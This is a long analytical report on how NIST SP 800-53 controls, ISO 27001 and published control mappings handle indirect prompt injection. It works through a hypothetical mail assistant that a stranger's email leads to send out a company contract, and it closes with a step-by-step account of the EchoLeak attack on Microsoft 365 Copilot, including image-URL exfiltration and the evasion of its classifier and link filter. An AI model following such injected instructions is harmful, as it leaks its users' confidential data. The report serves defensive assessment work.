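SI-10 requires the organisation to check that the inputs it lists are valid. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, places the control in the moderate and high baselines. An input is valid if it matches a specification for format and content, such as a character set, a length or a range. If a field accepts numbers from 1 to 100, the system should reject "387" and "abc". As evidence, the organisation would produce its list of inputs with their specifications and show that the system rejects malformed examples.

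A mail assistant can easily satisfy the input validation control. Its software can check that each message has proper headers, a known character encoding and a reasonable size, and the stranger's email passes because it is an ordinary email in all these respects. The control's discussion also mentions semantics, so a specification could say that a valid email contains no instructions for the assistant. But business email is full of requests, and deciding which ones are aimed at the assistant would take another language model or a statistical filter, both of which make mistakes. Such a check may be worth having, but it is attack detection, and calling it input validation makes it sound more reliable than it is.

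Another part of the discussion, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10* reproduces, comes close to describing prompt injection. Applications build messages that mix raw data with control information, and a component may then interpret an attacker's data as control information. The discussion recommends proper encoding and prescreening, which "prevents the content from being unintentionally interpreted as commands". This is roughly true for a database or a command shell, but for a language model, prescreening only makes attacks less likely to succeed. An assessor who takes the quoted claim literally could approve a filter that stops some attacks in the belief that it stops them all.

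SI-10(6) bans untrusted data injections, which taken literally includes prompt injection, and an assistant that reads outside mail would probably fail it. If the ban is read together with its discussion of parameterised interfaces and output escaping, it covers the assistant's database queries, and using placeholders in those queries satisfies it. Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite findings on the same product. The company can also avoid the question, because the closing sentence of myctrl.tools' *SI-10(6) Injection Prevention* limits the enhancement to the inputs the organisation listed under SI-10. If the company listed its web forms but not the bodies of emails, the stranger's message is out of scope.

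SI-10(5) is more promising because it restricts inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both. *SI-10 Information Input Validation* compares this to letting only authorised software run. Evidence that the control is in place would be a list of approved senders and a test showing that the model never receives mail from anyone else. With such a list, the stranger's email doesn't reach the model, so the attack fails. Rewording the email doesn't help the attacker, because the rule depends only on the sender.

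An assistant that accepts mail only from a list of approved senders can't summarise outside mail. The list also doesn't check what those senders pass on, so the stranger's message gets through if a colleague forwards it. The company may also choose to restrict formats instead of sources, so it could comply by accepting only plain text, which is what the stranger sent.

### Access enforcement and least privilege (AC-3 and AC-6)

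AC-3 requires a system to enforce approved authorisations for access to information and resources. NIST defines the active parties as "users or processes acting on behalf of users". The evidence for the control is an access policy, matching permissions in the file store, and a test in which the file store denies access to an account without those permissions.

The assistant is a process acting on behalf of its user, so it passes the checks at both the file store and the mail server. Neither check tests whether the process is following someone else's instructions.

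Most office systems also use *discretionary* access control, which AC-3(4) describes. Someone who has access to a file may pass it on to others, and the assistant can do the same on its user's behalf. Under *mandatory* access control, in AC-3(3), a system-wide policy limits what people and programs may do with information they have already obtained, and they cannot change that policy. NIST considers mandatory control most applicable where rules on classified or controlled information require it, and most companies' contracts fall outside those rules.

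Two other enhancements could have stopped the contract from leaving the company. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve specified actions. NIST presents it as a defence against insiders, and an assistant acting on a stranger's instructions poses much the same problem. AC-3(9) allows information to leave the system only if it has been checked as appropriate for release and the recipient has specified safeguards. Either enhancement could have helped only if the company had decided in advance that emailing a contract was serious enough to justify the delay.

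AC-6, least privilege, allows users and their processes only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". A company can show compliance with a list of the assistant's permissions, a reason for each, and records of periodic reviews. Whether the control stops the attack depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to be a mail assistant, the company can justify both searching files and sending mail, and the attack proceeds. Summarising this morning's messages requires neither, so software that gave the model only a mail-reading tool for that request would prevent it from doing what the stranger wants.

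The wording permits both readings. Organisations usually grant privileges to roles and accounts and review them periodically, so few assessors will object to the broader one. AC-2(6), an enhancement on account management, gives some support to the narrower reading because it covers privileges that change while a system is running, for example when someone's assignment changes. Under that reading, the software would have to set the privileges from the user's request before the model reads any mail, because after that the stranger may have influenced how the model interprets the task. If the user had asked the assistant to deal with every request in the inbox, the broad permissions might be necessary.

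AC-6(8) addresses almost the same problem as Hardy's story of the confused compiler. It bars listed software from running with higher privileges than the person using it, because that person might indirectly gain privileges nobody assigned to them. The compiler at Tymshare would have violated the control, since it could write to the billing file and the customer couldn't. The mail assistant complies because it has exactly its user's privileges, but the person who gains from them is a stranger who never ran the program.

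### The trust-authorization mismatch

*Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) explains why controls like these can be satisfied during an attack they seem designed to stop. Conventional access control grants privileges to an identity and assumes the program behind it follows fixed logic. But an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, so the agent can become less trustworthy mid-session while its permissions stay the same. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links, and the permission check is identical in both cases.

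One paper divides an agent's work into three stages. The agent forms *beliefs* from its inputs and turns them into *intentions*, which the system then checks against its *permissions*. The mail assistant goes wrong at the first stage, when the model treats the stranger's request as something its user wants. AC-3 and AC-6 apply at the third stage, where the file store and mail server receive only the finished request. The paper describes a similar case, in which hidden text in a web advertisement tells a phone's assistant to transfer money. The phone checks whether the assistant may read the screen and open the banking app, and both checks pass.

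Shi and colleagues propose to make permission depend on a ratio of trust to risk:

```
safety margin = (trust in beliefs × trust in intention) / risk of the action
```

For the advertisement, they set trust in beliefs at 0.09 because the text came from an unverified web page. They set trust in the intention at 0.3. The risk of a transfer is 1.0. The margin is 0.027, far below the threshold of 1.5, so the phone stops and asks the user.

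Taking the source of the text into account is sensible, but the numbers are hand-picked illustrations. If neither trust score can exceed 1, as seems intended, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach a margin of 1.5, so the phone would interrupt even a transfer that its owner had clearly requested. That may be tolerable for bank transfers, but if an assistant did this for every attachment, its users would soon get into the habit of clicking "yes".

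The paper also claims to prove that static permissions fail, but it proves only that no procedure can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. The same is true of ordinary programs, and it is a good reason to check each action when it happens, as AC-3 requires. Those checks would not stop the attack on the mail assistant, because the assistant never attempts a forbidden action.

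The paper's argument about checks that consider one step at a time is more relevant. Searching for a contract is harmless by itself, and so is sending most emails. A rule that could stop the attack has to connect the two, so when the assistant sends a message, the system must still have a record of where the attachment came from. Shi and colleagues' overview of published defences lists filters and anomaly detectors for the earlier stages, but its entry for permissions is "Addressed by Policy". SP 800-53 also leaves permissions to the company, which must fill in the blanks in the controls.

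### Separation and boundaries (SC-2, SC-3, SC-39 and SC-7)

Several controls in the System and Communications Protection family mostly separate things other than the developer's text and the stranger's, though they sound as if they would keep those two apart.

SC-2 requires a system to separate user functions from system management functions. A separate administration interface with its own accounts would satisfy it. This separation does not stop the attack, because reading mail, searching files and sending messages are all user functions. SC-39 requires a separate execution domain for each running process, usually its own region of memory, and a modern operating system provides most of the evidence of compliance. This stops one program from tampering with another, but it does not separate the system prompt from the stranger's email, which are in the same process and the same sequence of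 tokens.

SC-3 requires the organisation to isolate security functions from everything else, and an assessor would look for design documents showing that the code for access checks runs in a protected domain. If the file store and mail server make those checks, the company complies, but the attack still proceeds. If the developer had instead relied on a line in the system prompt telling the model never to send contracts outside the company, the model would be performing a security function while processing mail from strangers, and an assessor could reasonably record a failure. This reading stretches a control written with operating systems in mind, and a vendor might reply that the line was only an extra precaution. The finding would still be useful, because the obvious fix is to move the rule into ordinary code.

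SC-7, boundary protection, requires the organisation to monitor and control communications at the system's external boundary and at important internal ones. Evidence of compliance includes gateway and firewall settings and tests of traffic they should block. The stranger's email enters and the contract leaves through the company's mail gateway, both by permitted routes. The relevant trust boundary is between two passages of the same text, where a gateway cannot be placed.

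Enhancement SC-7(10) requires the organisation to prevent exfiltration and test for it. Companies often use software that scans outgoing mail for sensitive material. Such a scanner could catch the contract if the file carries a recognisable mark, regardless of why the assistant sent it. It would be more likely to miss the contract's terms if they were paraphrased in the body of a message.

### Logging (the AU family)

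AU-2 requires the organisation to choose which events to log, and AU-3 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. A sample of records with these fields is good evidence of compliance. After the attack, the company's records of the file search and the outgoing email would be accurate, but they would not show that a stranger's message had prompted either.

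AU-10, the non-repudiation control, could make this worse. It calls for strong evidence that a person, or a process acting on the person's behalf, performed an action. Here the evidence would correctly show that the user's assistant sent the contract, but a hurried investigator might hold that against the user.

The company can fix this within the AU family by recording the model's full input with every tool call. An investigator could then connect the outgoing message to the email that preceded it. AU-2 lets the company choose which events to log, and AU-14 covers auditing whole sessions. But the logs would also contain a great deal of private correspondence, and the enhancement AU-3(3) is meant to limit personal information in audit records. Better logs would help the company discover and explain the loss, but only after the contract had leaked.

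### Labels, flow rules and the reference monitor (AC-16, AC-4 and AC-25)

AC-16 requires the organisation to attach security attributes (in effect, labels) to the information it stores, processes or transmits, and to keep them attached. An assessor would want to see the permitted labels, records of changes to them, and a demonstration that they stay attached when the information is copied. The mail assistant needs labels for the source of each text (the user, the company or an outsider) and for the secrecy of each file.

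Stored files and messages are straightforward to label, but information in process is harder because once the model has read both an email and a contract, nothing in its output shows which words came from which. Shi and colleagues list this as an open research problem. A cautious developer can avoid it by having the software around the model keep the labels and treat everything the model produces after reading an outside message as influenced by an outsider. AC-16(1), which covers labels that change as information is combined, allows for this. The method is blunt, since a single newsletter marks the rest of the session, but an outsider can't remove the label by changing what the message says.

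AC-16(9) permits changes to labels only through validated "regrading mechanisms", which NIST wants to be single-purpose and limited in function. A general-purpose language model would not meet these criteria if it were used as a second model to read the email and clear the label when the message looks safe.

Labels don't stop anything by themselves. AC-4, information flow enforcement, supplies the rules. NIST explains that it governs where information can travel, in contrast to who may access it, which is exactly the distinction that AC-3 lacks. STIGViewer lists AC-4 in the moderate and high baselines, and a company might satisfy it with firewall rules alone. But the policy is one of the blanks, and for the mail assistant the company could write:

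- The assistant may send a file labelled "internal" to an outside address only after the user has confirmed the recipient on a screen that the model doesn't control.
- Once an outside message has entered the sequence, the assistant may not search company files until the user starts a new request.

The first rule keeps the contract inside the company even if the model follows every injected instruction, as long as someone has labelled the contract and the user reads the confirmation. AC-4(1) describes this kind of check, which compares the labels on information, its source and its destination. AC-4(9) provides for human review where software can't decide alone.

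The second rule concerns influence, and a similar rule could protect files from deletion as well as disclosure. Most of the examples under AC-4 concern the disclosure of secrets. The Biba policy, which NIST names under AC-3(3) as a way to protect the integrity of information, is a better precedent for influence. In its strict form, a process may not read anything less trustworthy than itself, so a model that can send mail may not read a stranger's message. David C's rule about dropping privileges is similar, and about as restrictive.

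Other AC-4 enhancements have the same difficulties as SI-10. AC-4(8) covers filters that check content, but NIST classes written language as unstructured data, which is hard to cover with rules about sensitivity or flow. AC-4(24) requires software to convert incoming data into a standard internal format and rebuild it, which NIST calls one of the most effective ways to stop attacks. For email, this could remove hidden text and malformed formatting, but the stranger's request would remain because it is part of the visible message that the user wants summarised.

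Finally, AC-25 requires a *reference monitor* to enforce the rules. This is a mechanism that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to analyse and test completely. A short program between the language model and its tools can serve as one, and research designs such as CaMeL work along these lines. The model itself can't, because it is far too large to analyse in this way and a stranger's email can change how it behaves. The program would look up the labels for each tool call, then allow it, refuse it or ask the user. Evidence that the control is met would be a design in which no tool call can bypass the program, together with an analysis and tests of its code.

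A monitor can work flawlessly and still enforce an inadequate policy. NIST's discussion describes monitors that restrict access by identity, and a monitor that checked only identity would approve the email with the contract. The company would have to combine AC-25 with the labels and flow rules above, or with AC-24(2), which covers decisions based on attributes other than identity.

Many companies will never implement these controls. According to CSF Tools' *AC-25*, the reference monitor is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, and neither is AC-16. NIST notes that most of the AC-4 enhancements are mainly for specialised products that move data between security domains, and that ordinary commercial products generally lack these features. A company that adopts the moderate baseline therefore gets SI-10, AC-3, AC-6 and the basic form of AC-4, and it can meet all four controls while the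 attack still works.

### ISO/IEC 27001 Annex A

The controls in ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lead to much the same result but are less detailed. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, mostly in a sentence or two each, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, contains the guidance. A system still satisfies the controls on restricting access to information (8.3) and logging (8.15) while the attack proceeds, for the same reasons that it satisfies AC-3 and AU-3.

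Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 has no separate control for input validation, which falls under application security requirements (8.26) and secure coding (8.28). The short statements of these controls don't assume a parser, but they also give an assessor nothing specific to check. Labelling (5.13), information transfer (5.14) and data leakage prevention (8.12) could together express the rule that contracts stay inside the company. No control in Annex A corresponds closely to the reference monitor. NIST publishes a mapping between the two catalogues but warns that mapped controls may not be equivalent, so a certificate under one is weak evidence that an organisation meets the other.

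### Does the gap lie only in the guidance?

One could reply that SP 800-53 is working as intended. NIST says that, with few exceptions, the controls are neutral about policy, technology and sector, and it expects organisations to work out how each one applies to the technology they use. It publishes advice on particular technologies, such as cloud services and industrial control systems, separately. On this view, AC-4, AC-16 and AC-25 already cover the mail assistant, and only a guide to applying them to agents is missing.

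The reply is convincing for those three controls. NIST published this revision in 2020, two years before prompt injection had a name, yet its vocabulary can still be used to write a rule that keeps the contract inside the company. A catalogue that named every new attack would also grow quickly and become outdated.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of agents that delegate work to other agents, gives the reply some further support. It derives eight security requirements and finds that no existing standard covers them all, but it concludes that the building blocks exist and nobody has yet combined them for this purpose. Of four widely used agent frameworks, three had no built-in way to confine an agent and the fourth had only a partial one. The paper also presents a commercial product built on the same principles, so it has a commercial interest in the gap it describes.

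The reply works less well for SI-10(6), whose discussion refers to a specific technology, an interpreter's parser. An organisation that follows it closely will protect its databases and may believe it has dealt with injection. AC-3 also has a gap, since it covers users and the processes that act for them but has no term for an outsider who has no access and whose words still determine what a process does. A company can record that person's influence as a label under AC-16, but only if someone there already understands the attack.

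AC-3 and AC-6 already limit what a deceived employee can do, but NIST also addresses the deception itself. AT-2(3) requires training in how to recognise social engineering, which NIST defines as an attempt to trick an individual into revealing information or taking a harmful action. NIST presumably included this entry because few organisations would prepare for phishing after reading only about least privilege. The same reasoning supports naming prompt injection somewhere in the catalogue.

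So the gap is mostly in the guidance and the baselines, and partly in the text of the controls. Closing it wouldn't require a new control family. NIST could revise the discussion of SI-10(6) to acknowledge interpreters that have no grammar, and an overlay for agents could select AC-16 and AC-25 and require a flow policy that accounts for outside influence. NIST amends the catalogue between full revisions, as it did in a minor release in August 2025, so changes on this scale are realistic. Until then, the company has to write the policy itself, and an assessor who doesn't know the attack may not notice that the policy is missing.

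### Controls and outcomes

| Control | Evidence that would satisfy it | Outcome for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | Specifications for listed inputs, and tests with malformed ones | Nothing to check, because the email is well formed |
| SI-10(5), trusted sources and formats | A list of approved senders or formats | Can express the defence, at the price of excluding outside mail |
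| SI-10(6), injection prevention | Parameterised queries and output escaping | Nothing to check, because English has no equivalent |
| AC-3, access enforcement | An access policy with matching permissions | Satisfied while the attack proceeds, unless the company adds stricter enhancements |
| AC-6, least privilege | A reason for each permission, and periodic reviews | Satisfied while the attack proceeds, unless permissions follow each request |
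| SC-2, separation of user and management functions | A separate administration interface | Satisfied while the attack proceeds |
| SC-3, security function isolation | Access checks in a protected domain | Satisfied while the attack proceeds, but may expose rules that exist only in the prompt |
| SC-39, process isolation | Separate memory for each process | Satisfied while the attack proceeds |
| SC-7, boundary protection | Gateway settings and tests of blocked traffic | Satisfied while the attack proceeds, though SC-7(10) may catch a marked file |
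| AU-2, AU-3 and AU-10, logging | Complete records that identify the account | Satisfied while the attack proceeds, with the user's name on every action |
| AC-16, security attributes | Labels that stay with the information | Can express the defence, if AC-4 supplies the rules |
| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Enforcement of the company's own flow policy | Can express the defence, if the policy covers labelled files and outside influence |
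| AC-25, reference monitor | A small, tested program that no tool call can bypass | Can express the defence, if its policy considers more than identity |

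## Comparing published control mappings

Several organisations have published *control mappings*, tables that link each threat to the controls said to address it, and most include a row for prompt injection. An assessor cannot simply copy one of these rows, because the mappings that cite SP 800-53 agree on only one control, SI-10 (input validation). SI-10 would not have kept the contract inside the company, because the stranger's email contains nothing for it to check.

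### MITRE's SAFE-AI

The most detailed of these mappings is MITRE's *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), written mainly for people who assess US federal systems, because NIST had not yet revised its catalogue to cover AI. It lists 100 controls that AI may affect and divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and networks), the AI platform (the application and its supporting software), the model, and the AI data. For each threat, the main table gives the controls for each element, the residual risk, and a related ATLAS technique.

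Indirect prompt injection gets six controls:

- AC-6, least privilege
- AU-6, review of audit records
- CM-5, restrictions on who may change the system
- SI-3, protection against malicious code
- SI-4, system monitoring
- SI-10, input validation

Kressel and colleagues map direct injection to AC-3 (access enforcement), SI-3, SI-4 and SI-10, but they don't explain individual choices. They may have picked AC-3 for direct injection because that attacker has an account the system can restrict, and AC-6 for indirect injection because the danger comes from the victim's own permissions.

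Most of the six controls would do little to protect the mail assistant. SI-3 covers malicious code, and the email contains none. CM-5 is irrelevant because the stranger changes nothing in the system. SI-4 might raise an alarm, but one file search followed by one email looks like ordinary office work. AU-6 could help the company discover the loss afterwards. AC-6 stops the attack only if the company sets permissions for each request rather than for the assistant's whole job.

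In both rows, the columns for the model and the AI data are empty. "AI data" means data for training and tuning, which excludes an email that the model reads while working. Kressel and colleagues call their four elements a comprehensive set, yet the stranger's message fits only as input to the platform. Input validation is therefore the natural control to choose, and the set has no obvious place to record who wrote the text.

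The residual risk column is the best part of the table. Because injected prompts can come from any uncontrolled source, "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be". Kressel and colleagues add that nobody can inspect a model's reasoning the way they can inspect ordinary software, so an attack may succeed with prompts that "do not appear to be malicious". The stranger's polite request is a good example. But the column has the same text for direct and indirect injection, and it doesn't mention what the company could lose. A manager who has to accept the risk would need to know that the assistant can send any file its user can open.

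### The useful controls are often in another row

The controls that would help the mail assistant most appear elsewhere in the same table. Under "Excessive Agency", Kressel and colleagues recommend limiting an AI component's tools and permissions to those absolutely necessary and requiring human approval for all actions. Under "Sensitive information disclosure", they describe prompts that make an AI leak data from connected sources, and they assign AC-4, the control on information flow. Many rows in the table refer to related threats for additional controls, but the two prompt injection rows don't.

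Looking up the attack by its ATLAS number, AML.T0051, gives yet another result. Three rows carry that number, covering direct injection, indirect injection, and altered documents that deceive text-recognition software. The third row lists four controls, of which only SI-10 appears in the other two rows. Together, the three rows list ten different controls and enhancements.

Google's *Controls* lists the safeguards in its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), which uses its own names instead of NIST SP 800-53 control numbers. For prompt injection, it lists three specific safeguards: validating input, validating output, and training and testing the model against hostile prompts. Red teaming, threat detection and several other measures apply to every risk.

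Output validation could have stopped the assistant from sending out the contract if the company had treated each tool call as output and checked it against a policy. But Google describes the safeguard only as dealing with "insecure output", and the assistant's request to send a file is well formed.

Google's Agent Permissions safeguard is a better fit. Google wants an agent's privileges to be "contextual and dynamic, adapting to the specific user query", which matches the narrower reading of AC-6, with privileges set for each request. But Google links Agent Permissions to insecure integrations, data disclosure and "Rogue Actions", not to prompt injection. It links the requirement that users approve an agent's actions only to data disclosure and "Rogue Actions".

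This split resembles the one between CWE-1427 and CWE-441. A company that looks up only "prompt injection" will find filters and better training but miss the limits on authority, which are listed under the consequences of prompt injection. An assessor should therefore look up both prompt injection and its consequences.

### An academic mapping and the NCSC's advice

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026), maps 17 threats to SP 800-53 control families. It maps prompt injection to the SI and AC families, with SI-10, AC-6 and AC-3 as examples. It maps jailbreaking to the same families, but the examples are SI-4, SI-7 (integrity of software and information) and AC-3. Another table in the thesis places both attacks under OWASP's single entry for prompt injection. An assessor who starts from that entry could end up with either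 list of examples, and the two share only AC-3.

Maloyan says that the choice of controls must follow a risk assessment, so the row for prompt injection is a starting point. The thesis also tests a set of defences for agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Across 847 scenarios, the defences cut the average success rate of attacks from 53.7 to 12.4 per cent. They include a table of permitted tool calls, which fits AC-3 or AC-6; tags that record where data came from, which resemble the labels in AC-16; and isolation of transfers between servers, which resembles the flow rules in AC-4. The row does not list AC-16 or AC-4.

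The NCSC's advice starts from a different place. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency recommends four steps:

- Make developers and security staff aware that some risk will remain whatever product they buy.
- Constrain the system with safeguards outside the model.
- Make injection harder, for example by marking which parts of a prompt are data.
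- Monitor logs for suspicious activity, such as failed tool calls.

The second step, which matches David C's rule about dropping privileges, would have kept the contract inside the company. The fourth step would probably have found nothing, because every tool call in the attack succeeded.

The NCSC links all four steps to *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). According to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*, the specification has 13 core principles and 72 more detailed "trackable" ones across five phases, from design to end of life. In December 2025, ETSI released an updated version as a European Standard, EN 304 223. The threats this standard addresses include indirect prompt injection, according to the public-sector news site Wired-Gov.

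### Counting the overlaps

The table below shows every SP 800-53 control that appears in Maloyan or in the two prompt injection rows of SAFE-AI. Google and the NCSC don't use these numbers, so their columns show the nearest equivalents.

| Control | Kressel and colleagues, indirect | Kressel and colleagues, direct | Maloyan | Google | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | No | Yes | Yes | Under other risks | No |
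| AC-6, least privilege | Yes | No | Yes | Under other risks | Yes |
| AU-6, audit record review | Yes | No | No | Under other risks | Yes |
| CM-5, restrictions on changes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | For all risks | Arguably |
| SI-10, input validation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For indirect injection, Kressel et al. and Maloyan list seven different controls in total and have two in common, SI-10 (input validation) and AC-6 (least privilege). For direct injection, they list five in total and have two in common. The two SAFE-AI rows list seven in total and have three in common. SI-10 is the only control that appears in all three SP 800-53 columns. Google also has an equivalent control, so the NCSC is the only one of the sources compared that doesn't recommend input validation.

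These counts depend heavily on method. Merged, the two SAFE-AI rows contain every control on Maloyan's list, which could be reported as complete agreement. But Maloyan's row and SAFE-AI's row for indirect injection match on 95 of the 100 controls in SAFE-AI, and 93 of those matches are controls that both leave out. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate at best, and even this figure is weak evidence because Maloyan offers only examples.

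A mapping from RAND, the US research organisation, adds to the variation by linking prompt injection to continuous monitoring for unusual inputs or outputs. This corresponds to SI-4 in SAFE-AI but to no control in Maloyan's row.

### No answer key

Disagreement between mappings doesn't show which one is wrong, and there is no official answer to check them against. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, studied this problem for mappings produced by a language model, which many organisations now use because mapping controls takes so much work. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group, has 243 control objectives. Voicu had a model sort 20 of them by their role in managing risk, such as preventing a loss or supporting a decision.

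The model agreed well with a human expert (kappa 0.847). For 11 of the 20 controls, Voicu could also derive an answer by chaining published crosswalks through a third framework. The model matched only seven of these answers (kappa 0.463). Voicu attributes the four mismatches to differences in how the crosswalks interpret the same control. So a mapping can look reliable when checked against one expert but much less reliable against published crosswalks.

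Voicu also wrote eight pairs of control descriptions that used nearly the same words for different functions, such as assessing a threat and resisting it. The model told only three pairs apart. The samples are small, but the distinction matters for prompt injection because SI-4 and AU-6 can reveal an attack, whereas AC-6 can prevent the damage. A mapping that lists them together makes them look interchangeable, so a company could choose the two that are easiest to buy.

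### A filled cell looks like coverage

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, is the largest of these projects. It links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, and OWASP suggests using it to find gaps in coverage. PkgStats' *GenAI Security Crosswalk* describes an earlier version with 41 vulnerabilities and 20 frameworks. If every vulnerability has an entry for every framework, the crosswalk grew from 820 entries to 1,275. Contributors probably did not test every entry against an attack.

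The earlier version invited users to "Score your coverage in 60 seconds" by selecting the frameworks they already implement. This could work well for finding empty cells, which mark risks that have no control and deserve attention. But a filled cell only means someone thought the control was relevant.

A good score against SP 800-53 could be misleading. According to the list in SAFE-AI, all seven controls in the comparison above belong to the moderate baseline. A company that has adopted this baseline can therefore mark every control that Kressel and colleagues or Maloyan name for prompt injection as met without changing anything about its mail assistant. The 100 controls in SAFE-AI do not include AC-16 (labels) or AC-25 (the reference monitor), which could help enforce a rule that keeps the contract inside the company.

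Percentages strengthen the impression of coverage. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how well SP 800-53 covers each of the matrix's 243 objectives, with an average of 74.4 per cent. Some of the entries are plainly wrong. "Input Validation" is matched with controls on engineering principles, boundary protection and information flow, but not with SI-10, the control for input validation. "Prompt Differentation" [sic] sounds like the objective closest to prompt injection, but its explanation is about fairness testing and human oversight. The explanation for "Agents Security Boundaries" is about machine learning pipelines. The explanations seem to have been written for a different list of objectives, but their entries still count towards the average.

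### Mappings borrow from one another

Errors like these can spread because people often build one mapping on top of another. OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition of its Top 10 list for language model applications has expanded mappings to NIST, ATLAS and CWE. According to Cyber Security News, the NIST documents are the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile. SP 800-53 is not among them, although a federal assessor would probably assume that "mapped to NIST" includes it.

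The new edition also maps its risks to the CSA matrix. An assessor could therefore go from OWASP to the matrix, and then to SP 800-53 through Open Security Architecture. Going through "Prompt Differentation" would lead to three general controls on software development (SA-3, SA-8 and SA-11). These controls would be of almost no use against the stranger's email, even though each step in the mapping has a published source.

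Borrowing between documents also makes their agreement look stronger than it is. The NCSC aligns its advice with the ETSI specification. Wired-Gov reports that the European Standard builds on guidelines from the NCSC and its US counterpart and on the UK government's code of practice, and that the government will update the code to match the standard. Consistent rules are easier to follow, but a recommendation that appears in the code, the standard and the NCSC's advice represents roughly one independent opinion.

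The agreement on SI-10 may have a similar explanation. Anyone who thinks of prompt injection as a kind of injection will look for input validation, because SQL injection belongs there. There is no sign that Maloyan copied from SAFE-AI.

### Controls without a test

An assessor can't check a mapping that names only a family, such as SI or AC, because each family contains many controls. A numbered control is better, but only if someone has worked out what it requires for prompt injection. Kressel and colleagues try to work this out in a long appendix of interview questions and expected answers. For SI-10, the assessor asks what input validation the platform contains to prevent indirect prompt injection. The expected answer is the same question reworded as a statement, with a blank for the name of the checks.

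Any vendor with a filter can complete that sentence without providing evidence of how often the filter fails or what happens when it does. One expected answer to a question about direct injection refers to indirect injection instead, and the mistake is easy to miss because the answers contain so little detail.

For the mail assistant, a testable version of AC-6 might be: "While the assistant is handling a request to summarise mail, the tools for searching files and sending messages are unavailable." An assessor can try to call those tools during such a request and check whether the software blocks the calls. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the stranger's email is. None of the mappings contains a requirement this specific, partly because such a requirement depends on what the company wants its assistant to do.

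### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is the obvious body to turn general controls into specific guidance. It can do so through an *overlay*, a tailored selection of controls with added instructions for one kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, proposes a series of overlays covering five uses: language model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. The mail assistant would fall under single agents and probably also under language model assistants.

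As of 2 December 2026, NIST had released an annotated outline for predictive AI, dated January, but no draft for assistants or agents. It intends to use the attack taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, so the eventual overlays should at least be able to distinguish direct from indirect injection.

In October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS to comply with an executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". SI already stands for System and Information Integrity in SP 800-53, so readers of federal documents will now have to work out which meaning "SI controls" refers to.

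### Why assessors use mappings anyway

Companies are already deploying assistants, so assessors can't wait for NIST to finish. Kressel and colleagues make a practical case for working with the existing catalogue. Federal agencies follow NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework, and SAFE-AI changes only three of the steps: preparing, selecting controls and assessing. Because the controls are familiar, assessment teams can keep most of their procedures and add questions only where AI makes a difference.

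A finding under AC-6 (least privilege) goes into a report that managers already read, with an owner and a deadline for the repair. A security team can probably get funding to fix it sooner than it can get approval for a new programme on prompt injection. Even a vague mapping has some value if it leads an assessor who has never heard of the attack to ask what the assistant can do after it reads outside mail. Kressel and colleagues worry that assessors used to conventional software will otherwise miss such threats.

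The longer mappings also cover who is responsible for each control, which the shorter tables omit. SAFE-AI treats most controls on AI services as *hybrid*, meaning that a company that rents its model may inherit part of a control from the provider but must establish which part and implement the rest itself. For prompt injection, the provider can train the model to resist injected instructions, but only the company can decide whether an assistant that reads strangers' email should be able to open the company's contracts.

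## Checking the controls against real incidents

Several real attacks resemble the invented mail assistant example. The attacker's text got past whatever filters existed, and the permission checks then approved what the assistant did. But in most of these cases, a conventional flaw, such as a token with too much access, also contributed to the attack. This is the best evidence for the view that ordinary controls are enough.

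Most of these attacks are demonstrations that researchers built and reported to the vendor before any attacker is known to have used them. But the February 2026 attack on the coding tool Cline reached real users.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built an attack on it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step.

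The attacker had no access to Copilot and only sent an employee an email. The email contained no malware, and its instructions were worded like an ordinary request to the recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, using the employee's own right to read those documents.

Copilot couldn't send mail by itself, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The injected text made Copilot include an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, and that request sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

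Microsoft had several controls in place, and two of them failed. A classifier for injected prompts missed the email because it looked like office correspondence. A filter that removed external links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. Other controls worked as specified. The file permissions were correct, since the employee was entitled to read everything Copilot found. The page could load images only from a list of approved sites, which didn't include the attacker's. But the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address on request, so the data left through an approved server.

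That service is a type of flaw that security staff knew about long before language models. Without it, the no-click version of the attack would have failed, though the attack could still have worked if an employee clicked on a link.

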